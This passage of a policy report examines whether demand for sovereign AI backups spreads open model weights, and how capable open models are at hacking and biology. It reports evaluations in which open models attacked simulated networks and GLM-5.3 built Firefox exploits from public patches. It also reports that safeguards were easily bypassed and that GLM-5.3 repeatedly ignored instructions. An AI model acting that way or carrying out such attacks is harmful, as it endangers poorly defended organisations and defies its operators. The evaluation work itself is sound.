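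Patell and Guest suggest a form of escrow that would not require handing over weights. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise of access, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They call this idea speculative and see three difficulties: deciding when the deposit should end, setting its size, and preventing a powerful country from taking it back by force. An access agreement could settle the timing by keeping the chips abroad for as long as the promise lasted. But seizing the chips would not give the host the model it had lost access to. It would have to run something else on them, most likely an open-weight model, and so would still depend on having weights locally.

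Supporters can also point out that the government began making exemptions within two weeks of the June order. This shows that officials can separate trusted users from the rest, and they might do so in a day if they had a list prepared in advance. The exemptions are much weaker evidence that allies can expect the same treatment, because the first ones went to American organisations.

A state with no leverage of its own would do better in a coalition, where its purchases count together with those of other members. Stanford FSI also notes that philanthropic organisations have begun to broker agreements between American AI companies and developing countries for particular uses. These agreements may bring AI to places that the market and governments have neglected, but an export order could suspend them as easily as any other contract.

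## Whether demand for resilience adds to the spread of weights

An access guarantee does not move the weights, but a local copy may give them to people who did not have them before. Supporters of local copies reply that the weights circulate anyway, because Chinese companies were publishing strong open models well before the June 2026 shutdown. If they are right, local copies add little to the spread.

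### A way to measure added spread

For a single public release, added spread depends on how much the demand for backups changed the chance of publication, and on how long everyone would otherwise have waited for an equally capable open model. As a rough formula,

added spread = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *m*.

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that the developer publishes the weights given the demand, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability without it, and *m* is the number of months until someone else publishes a model at least as capable. The result is the expected number of extra months the weights are available.

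Suppose interest from banks and ministries raises the chance of a release from 70 to 80 per cent, and a rival would publish an equivalent model five months later (*m* = 5). The added spread is 0.1 × 5, or half a month. If a national model exists only because a government feared a cut-off, the demand accounts for the whole release, so the first factor is 1. But the added spread is still zero if people can already download a better model, because *m* is then zero.

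Capability here means dangerous capability, not general performance. The formula covers only public releases. A private copy adds one holder and needs separate treatment.

Nobody can observe *p*<sub>0</sub>, so any estimate must rely on indirect evidence: the developer's stated reasons, who funded the model, and how it compares with open models already available. Stated reasons are the least reliable, because companies advertise independence to buyers regardless of why they built the product. Funding is better evidence, because if a government pays for a model and wants its weights public, the government's motives probably explain the release.

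### What sovereignty budgets buy

Most government projects in this area provide computers. Meinhardt and colleagues found that by June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories" (ready-made data centres for AI) in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. Selling a country a data centre doesn't spread weights, though the owner can later use it to run a large open model or train a new one.

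The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government projects. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the August 2026 version covers 184 projects, of which 59 per cent concern infrastructure, 32 per cent models and 9 per cent data. The share of projects disclosing a foreign partner fell from 69 per cent when the index first appeared in April to 63 per cent in August, when American companies were involved in four-fifths of the projects that disclosed one. Projects that name no foreign partner may still depend on foreign technology, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

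The index measures demand for backups imperfectly. The methodology in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) limits it to government-backed projects outside the United States and China, so it excludes cases such as a bank downloading a fallback model for itself. Governments also have other reasons to spend, such as jobs, local languages and data protection. CNAS (2026) wrote in February that sovereign AI's appeal reflects "in significant part" unease about American policy, but this is a judgement, and nobody has measured the share.

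Some of the money creates new copies of closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI had 18 country partnerships by June 2026, about half of them linked to Stargate, its programme for building data centres that can run its models inside the partner country. A model has to be on the machines that run it, so each such centre is another site with a copy to protect. Disconnected clouds for defence and intelligence agencies can also add copies, and customers buy them partly to keep working if someone uses a "kill switch". Few of these copies would exist without a demand for local control. But the developer or a cloud company usually still controls them, and some of the planned copies will never be made. OpenAI has already shelved its British Stargate project.

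### National models

A ministry that adapts Meta's Llama to its own language produces new weights but not a new base model. Adapting an existing model is the most common approach. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026) analysed the 50 language-model projects listed in the index in January. Of the 40 that disclosed how they built their models, 19 adapted an existing open model, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both. Llama was the most popular base, followed by models from Mistral, Google and Alibaba.

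Anyone could already download these base models, so adapting one for translation or tax advice adds almost nothing to the spread of dangerous capabilities. But adaptation can sometimes make a model more capable. K2-Think, a reasoning model that the United Arab Emirates released in September 2025, builds on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Such a model adds to the hazard only if it is better at something dangerous than the other open models available when it is released.

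Demand for resilience more clearly adds to the spread of weights when countries train models from scratch. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that more countries are doing this because they worry that foreign providers may cut them off. It puts these models at about 40 per cent of all model projects, a new high, but finds that all of them "lag far behind the frontier". About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

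South Korea's A.X K1, which CNAS describes in unusual detail, is one of the more ambitious national models. A consortium led by the telecommunications company SK Telecom built it under a government programme. The model's technical report lists reducing "reliance on foreign proprietary models" as one aim. The state provided grants of undisclosed size, and SK Telecom bought the chips itself. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time, and the consortium trained it for about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips.

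By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A.X K1 has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a fiftieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold once used in US export controls on closed weights. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, but a gap of that size makes it unlikely that A.X K1 gave attackers anything new.

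Anyone may download A.X K1 and use it commercially, and this openness is typical. By Chavez's count, 43 of the 50 model projects had released their weights in some form or announced that they would. Only three, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam, were clearly closed.

A government can protect itself from a cut-off without publishing a model, as Oman does by keeping its Moein model for internal government use. Governments usually publish for other reasons, such as helping local companies, so they could withhold a dangerous model and still have their own backup. That choice may become important. Chavez notes that Japan, India, Germany and South Korea are all pursuing models meant to reach the frontier, and if one succeeds and follows the usual practice, its weights will be public.

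### New Western open models

On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, calls it the largest and strongest open release from a Western lab, but says it trails the leading Chinese open models. Inkling came out a month after the Fable shutdown, too soon for the shutdown to have prompted its training.

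Buyers may also want such a model for reasons unrelated to a cut-off. Ferrari emphasises the wish to keep data and accumulated know-how inside the company, citing an argument by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that customers of closed models give their suppliers knowledge as well as money. A firm with that worry would want its own copy even if its supplier were perfectly reliable, so not all demand for Inkling counts as resilience demand. Stronger Chinese weights were also already public, so *m* was probably close to zero anyway.

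Nvidia's Nemotron models have a more direct link to independence. Palantir has announced a product with Nvidia for running them in "sovereign environments" at US agencies and critical infrastructure. Nvidia pays for Nemotron's development, and its chip sales give it its own reason to publish the models. The agencies own the weights of the versions they adapt and can keep them private, so the arrangement needn't give outsiders anything beyond the Nemotron weights they can already download.

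Buyers who want resilience could still influence Nvidia despite its commercial motive, because they are among its customers. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that Nvidia is courting governments and telecommunications companies partly because the large American cloud companies are designing their own chips. If fear of being cut off leads customers to buy data centres, and free models also help to sell them, then that fear contributes to the release of those models even if nobody at Nvidia cares about resilience. How much it contributes is unknown. Reflection presents a similar problem, since Kostanyan's public case against concentration is also a way to find customers.

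Buyers' wishes could have a larger effect through lobbying, since a change in the law affects every later model. The July 2026 letter that Nvidia published told policymakers that organisations want assurance "that they will not become locked into a single provider". But given what most of its signatories sell, the letter is better evidence of what suppliers want than of what buyers want. Some of the startups behind the other July letter, however, used open models themselves.

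Ferrari supports a more specific change, proposed by Nadella and the technology analyst Ben Thompson: a US law that would stop closed-model companies from forbidding distillation in their terms of service, at least for US companies. Western open developers could then train on the answers of the best closed models, instead of on those of Chinese models such as Kimi K2.5, which Thinking Machines used in training Inkling. If Congress passed such a law to give buyers better models to own, open models would probably catch up with closed ones sooner. That could spread dangerous capabilities further than ministries would by downloading an existing model, however many did so.

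### Why developers publish or withhold

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so Chinese companies' reasons for publishing matter most. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares their approach to that of early American internet companies, which gave away email and social networks and made money elsewhere. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe Chinese support for open weights as a response to a shortage of computing power. A company short of chips has good reason to let foreign users run its model on their own chips. Open weights also give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for.

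USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a US government commission on China, leaves open whether Chinese companies publish weights out of preference or necessity. If a company publishes only because it lacks chips, it may stop when it has enough.

In this strategy, foreign demand for independence is mainly something for China to exploit. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese companies entered foreign telecommunications markets. The weights cost a foreign government almost nothing, but it needs chips, software and support to use them, and Chinese companies can sell those. If that is the plan, a government afraid of an American cut-off is a likely customer. But low prices also attract customers, and DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, nearly a year and a half before the Fable shutdown. This suggests that *p*<sub>0</sub> was already high for Chinese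 models.

Free downloads also earn a developer little money to train its next model. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* relays a judgement that Chinese labs could not keep training expensive models and releasing them free, and reports that some had begun to withhold their newest weights. Alibaba kept its flagship models closed from late 2025, then announced an open one in July 2026, days after President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai. A ministry has little influence on decisions like these if it quietly downloads a fallback model for free, and more if it pays for hosting, support or chips.

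Meta's recent behaviour is the best evidence that demand alone doesn't produce a release. In the CNAS index, 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose a base use Llama, so governments had good reason to want its successors. But Meta did not publish the weights of its newer Muse Spark model. Chavez reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities had crossed the company's own threshold for high risk. Meta may also have had commercial reasons for withholding the weights.

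### China's draft export controls

China's government may also decide which weights foreigners can get. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write malicious software on their own.

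The draft would ban some technology exports and require licences for others on a restricted list. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would cover core technology for large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and for agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which the draft does not cover.

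The draft is lenient towards open releases. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls, so they would not affect a ministry's stored copy of Kimi K3. New open releases would need a licence, but a Chinese state-media commentary, republished as 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?"), says that approval would follow almost as soon as a company filed. Exporters have had to register some transfers since the day the draft appeared, and the commentary reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed open releases. The commentary is an official defence of the policy, but those two releases would be hard to explain if Beijing had blocked open releases.

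The commentary also lists some of the draft's numerical thresholds, including training with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, having over 2 trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 has over 2 trillion parameters, so a successor of similar size would probably need the easy licence.

Like the American classification 4E091, the draft is in one respect stricter about private copies of weights than public ones. A foreign bank that wanted a restricted closed model on its own servers might have to wait while officials considered a licence, but the model's developer could publish the weights almost immediately.

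Several analysts expect Beijing to become stricter. Cheung and Wang thought in August that it was moving towards a system in which developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review and the most sensitive would stay in China. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicted that the country's most powerful models would probably not stay freely downloadable. CNAS (2026) reports that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about options as severe as barring public release. Its analysis of the draft, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, calls the controls a potential shift in Beijing's embrace of open models.

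The October draft is milder than the crackdown in those forecasts, but it would give officials a way to impose one. Once companies must file before each release, the ministry could fairly easily replace near-automatic approval with a real review. Webster points out that people have been predicting a Chinese crackdown since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, yet open releases have continued. Beijing's own security and commercial aims seem likely to influence its decision more than foreign banks' continuity plans.

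### If open models become scarce

Countries that now adapt foreign models might start training their own if Meta and the Chinese companies published less. Chavez thinks some would, and that their models would add to the supply of published weights, since most national projects publish theirs. A restriction meant to limit proliferation could therefore create new developers.

Some evidence from Europe supports this. During 2025, a growing share of its new national models came from projects that started from scratch, such as Apertus, Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM. The index recorded no new project built on Mistral that year after Poland's PLLuM in February. Mistral was still publishing models, so a shortage of them can't explain the change. These governments wanted to build their own models even when they had a European one to adapt. Some may distrust the alternatives. The Centre for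 Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that relying uncritically on Chinese open models would just replace one dependency with another.

The index doesn't yet show a rush to build models. In January it contained 17 projects that trained wholly from scratch and 4 that combined the two approaches. CNAS counted 21 from-scratch projects in June, which is a rise of four in about six months if that total excludes the mixed projects, but possibly no rise if it includes them. Infrastructure made up 80 per cent of the new projects in the first half of the year. The data end in June, so they can show little of the effect of that month's shutdown and none of the effect of China's October draft.

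Few governments could afford to train a frontier model, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate costs billions of dollars. The ten biggest spenders account for roughly 90 per cent of all disclosed sovereign AI investment, and the total for any other country is rarely more than a few hundred million dollars. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) judges from the experience of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, though they need not depend on the United States or China. Most countries facing a shortage would probably keep an older open model, adapt one from a remaining supplier or pay for access to a closed one.

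The few builders would still matter more if open models became scarce. A.X K1 adds little today because people can download stronger Chinese models. But suppose Chinese companies stopped publishing, a later Korean model became the best open model in the world, and nobody else would have released its equal for a year. If fear of a cut-off was the only reason the Korean model existed, the added spread would be (1 − 0) × 12, or twelve months. The harm would depend on what the model could do, but nobody could argue that equally capable weights would have been circulating anyway.

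### How good the evidence is for each route

The grades below rate the evidence for the claim that demand for resilience has put weights into more hands, or onto more machines, than would otherwise have had them. "Good" means buyers or funders sought the copies at least partly for independence. "Weak" means the demand exists but another motive could explain the outcome. A good grade does not mean the copies are dangerous.

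| Route | Evidence that demand adds copies | Capability compared with public models |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted national models | Good for new versions; none for new base models | Mostly similar to the models they adapt |
| National models trained from scratch | Good | Well behind so far |
| Closed models on local or disconnected machines | Fairly good, though data-protection rules also create demand | Can be ahead, but the copies are private |
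| New Western open models | Weak; chip sales and data control also explain them | Behind the best Chinese models in July 2026 |
| Lobbying for looser rules | Weak; suppliers dominate, and nobody has traced a release to it | Could affect every later model |
| Users who become builders | Weak for scarcity as the cause; good for fear of a cut-off | Behind now, but some aim for the frontier |

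## How dangerous today's downloadable models are

Extra copies of a model's weights matter only if the model can help someone do serious harm. Most tests of open models concern hacking, because researchers can build a target, let a model attack it and measure how far it gets. In the summer and autumn of 2026, such tests showed open models gaining the kind of hacking ability that had led Anthropic to limit access to Mythos in April. There is much less evidence about biological weapons, and most of it comes from closed models.

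### The British tests of July 2026

AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks that test narrow skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. It graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

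AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

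AISI therefore estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI trusts the network result less than the other result because it has few such networks, and a model that stalls may be bad at following a long plan rather than bad at hacking.

These tests could understate or overstate the danger. AISI did not tune the open models as a determined attacker might, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. But the test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company.

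Open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by trying more often, as long as nobody notices the failures.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The open model GLM-5.2 matched only closed models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make a similar jump.

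### Kimi K3 in the joint British and American test

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on the simulated network and on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches toward a working attack. The last stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the target.

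| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the network, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of the network, of 10 attempts | None | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best |

The 76 per cent average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

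K3 carried out the whole attack in one of ten attempts, a result statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate were 10 per cent, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody gives it a way in.

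The table probably overstates the difference between what criminals can do with closed models and with downloadable ones. The testers measured the closed models' full ability by switching off external safeguards that stay on in the public versions. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached a similar view of K3. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on a harder set of problems.

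K3 did better on general tests than on these hacking tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) places it behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, could explain the difference. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's answers. Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. If that explanation is right, an open model could be a good backup for ordinary work and still be fairly poor at hacking. But a developer can also train a model specifically to hack, as Z.ai did with its next model.

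### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox experiment

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. On 14 August 2026, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing because the model had become so good at this, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two models in Z.ai's comparison.

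Outside testers agreed that the model was a large advance:

- CAISI assessed it on 17 September and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that its ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
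- Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. That should worry a ministry planning to give the model access to important systems in an emergency, even if no attacker is involved.

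Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They say that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. The Claude result deserves more caution because Anthropic was testing its own product. AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, so closed models are vulnerable too. Anyone who holds an open model's weights can remove its safeguards, so how strong they were originally matters mostly for people who use the model through a hosting service.

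An experiment by the research group Epoch AI gives the clearest picture of practical harm. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches them. Security specialists call this interval the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A person could have lost files and saved passwords just by visiting a malicious page.

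Each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours to develop, according to a Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) ("GLM 5.3 turns fixes into vulnerabilities"). The researchers reported the vulnerability to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They also spent about $100,000 trying a similar attack on Chrome, but failed. The difference suggests that a software company's practices can matter as much as the model, though a better model may still succeed against Chrome.

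Skilled people could already exploit the patch gap before AI. GLM-5.3 made such an attack affordable for people who lack both the skills and the money to hire someone who has them. The experiment does not show that criminals have done the same.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its next open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model, which launched on 23 October, as the existing K3 with much more training. The company says it removed material about cyberattacks from the training. The weights became public in early November.

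*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the removal of hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent and the original K3 33.3 per cent. Without the removal, the added training would have raised the score by about 57 points. The released version still scored about 48 points above K3, or five-sixths of that gain.

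This is probably because exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as ordinary programming. A model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, write more code and learn from failed attempts. K3.1 Pro improved at all these tasks, and on one test of programming agents it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that removed enough training to make the model a poor hacker might also make it a poor programmer, and few buyers would then want it as a backup.

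Moonshot's restraint also did little to reduce the hacking ability available to attackers. DeepSeek reported that its open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, and even the uncut version of K3.1 Pro would have been only about five points ahead. By NTIA's standard of marginal risk, K3.1 Pro therefore added little hacking ability, at least on this measure.

All these numbers come from Moonshot, which has an interest in appearing careful and in drawing attention to a rival's model. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro by early December. The in-house scores cannot be compared with ExploitBench scores, though K3 happened to score about a third on both. The amount of further training needed to restore what Moonshot left out is also unknown.

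### What "months behind" means

The gap between open and closed models varies with how it is measured, even for the same open model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in general ability, but similar to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, in hacking.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones on that index by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a second index, for hacking, that draws on about fifteen benchmarks. In October, GLM-5.3 led the open models on the hacking index and trailed closed models by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Open models were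 about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

The safety group Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to measure the gap at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Measure | Open models tested | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
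| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | Several | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Buyers of backup AI would like open models to be only slightly behind closed ones in general ability but far behind in hacking. Epoch's figures show a small difference in that direction, but CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 show the opposite. Together, these figures don't suggest that open models reliably become useful before they become dangerous.

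A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Lyptus Research estimates the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task takes a human, and finds that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Since open models trail closed ones by the same 5.7 months, they can handle tasks about half as long. Spending more on each attempt can make a bigger difference than that. When GPT-5.3-Codex could process five times as much text, it went from handling 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks, a gain equal to about ten months of progress at the recent pace. If open models respond similarly, an attacker with a larger budget could do more with one than a typical user could with a newer closed model.

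The measurements have biases. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a threshold probably had some luck, and that closed models may have more chances to be lucky if testers run more of them. It also distinguishes the backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but nobody could have known this when o1-preview came out in September 2024. A bank deciding how quickly to fix its software needs the forward-looking gap, which it can't know until an open model has caught up.

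Sudden jumps in capability make this harder to judge. Epoch estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking. GLM-5.3 came out in August. If it trails the best closed models by six or seven months, it is level with those of January or February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks, as Mythos Preview can, but it may not be as good at building them.

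### Biological risk

The best evidence on biology concerns frontier models in general. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compared non-experts who used such models with non-experts who had only the internet. Both groups had to write instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. Those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If, for example, 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 54 per cent of the other group did.

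AISI also found models up to 90 per cent better than human experts at advising people whose experiments were going wrong. It had laboratories check some of the written plans, which makes this better evidence than a biology quiz. But to make a weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a feasible plan, and has to avoid being caught.

The usual gap between open and closed models may not apply to these results. The same report puts that gap at four to eight months. If it applied here, open models would have reached the level of late 2025 by the summer of 2026. However, AISI warned in its July study that its hacking tests support no conclusions about other abilities. A developer might have removed biological data from an open model's training, or the model might have learned less biology.

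There are few direct tests of open models. OpenAI's 2025 assessment of gpt-oss found no substantial increase in danger, but it is over a year old and covers a much weaker model. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, and that someone who hosts it can get around its safeguards. These findings show that the model will answer such questions, but not that its answers would help an attacker.

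Muse Spark, which crossed Meta's threshold for chemical and biological risk, provides indirect evidence about open models. It scored 155 on Epoch AI's general index, while Kimi K2.6, a leading open model from the same month, scored 152, and the margins of error overlap. General ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, but it would be surprising if every later and stronger open model were safely below the level that worried Meta. An independent institute could resolve much of the uncertainty by repeating AISI's study with K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, with the safeguards removed.

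Filtering training data is more promising in biology than in hacking. Dangerous biology depends more on specialised facts, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily be prompted to reveal them. But the filtered models that resisted malicious retraining in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 experiment had only about seven billion parameters, and K3 is 400 times larger. A larger model may infer more of the facts left out of its training data, or make better use of facts from other sources. Filtering also has to happen before release, so it doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

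Moonshot's removal of hacking data shows that at least one leading open developer will filter for safety. Filtering works rather badly for hacking, though hacking was also what K3's critics were worried about.

### Hardware, money and skill

Kimi K3's size is an obstacle to misuse because few criminals own a machine that can run it. If each of its 2.8 trillion parameters is compressed to half a byte, as is common, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and a user would need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, which leaves room for long requests and many users at once.

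But they can rent one. At an illustrative $3 an hour for each chip, 64 chips cost about $4,600 a day. That would deter someone attacking for fun but not a gang that expects a large ransom. Attackers can also pay a hosting company per request, in which case a long attack attempt with V4-Pro can cost $1.19. This is cheaper but riskier, because the host may notice the abuse.

Smaller models weaken the limit further. Z.ai also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the same compressed form, its weights would fit on two of the chips described above. *a year to fix security*, an opinion piece by a software developer on jyn.dev, argues that almost anyone with some savings could run Flash day and night, and that it needs hardly any human help with attacks. However, the government and Irregular tests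 used the larger GLM-5.3, and Flash may be much weaker.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best AI by a year or less in performance. If that continues, hardware limits will delay amateurs' access to a given ability by months, while well-funded groups will get it as soon as someone publishes the weights.

Skill and opportunity are harder to measure. An attacker has to choose a target, find a way in, turn stolen data into money and avoid the police. A model that can attack a badly defended test network may also fail against a bank with a security team. These obstacles are the main reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of damage. They should protect large, well-defended organisations better than small hospitals and town councils, whose networks are more like the test network.

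### When an adequate backup is also a hazard

How capable a buyer's model must be depends on what has to keep running during a cut-off. The table matches some common needs with models that could meet them.

| Work that must continue | Model that would do | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Translating, summarising and answering letters | A small or adapted national model | Low |
| Ordinary programming | GLM-5.3 Flash or Kimi K3.1 Pro | Real for hacking, though anyone can already download them |
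| Finding flaws in one's own software | GLM-5.3 or a successor | High, because attackers want the same skill |
| Everything the best closed models do | No open model yet | New, if someone publishes one |

A tax office can therefore have a backup that is good enough and nearly harmless, particularly if the model's developer filtered out dangerous biology. A company that uses AI to write software will find such a backup harder to get, because any open model that satisfies demanding programmers will probably also be good at hacking. K3.1 Pro kept most of its gain in hacking even though Moonshot had tried to prevent it.

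Nearly all the capabilities that make a model useful for cyber defence also make it useful for attacks. GLM-5.3 is already a significant danger to poorly defended targets, as the Firefox experiment showed for software that is updated slowly. Storing a copy does not add to the danger, because the weights are already public.

Future releases are a harder case than today's models. Buyers who accept a backup that is a year behind can use weights that are already online, but those who want to stay within a few months of the best closed models need a stronger open release every few months. Each release would give defenders less time to prepare.

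## Whether privately held copies stay secure

A buyer who wants a stronger backup than the open models can pay a closed developer to install its model on the buyer's premises. If the installation is properly independent, the model keeps running when the developer's own service stops. This arrangement is compatible with non-proliferation only as long as the weights don't leak from those premises.

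### Which developers do this

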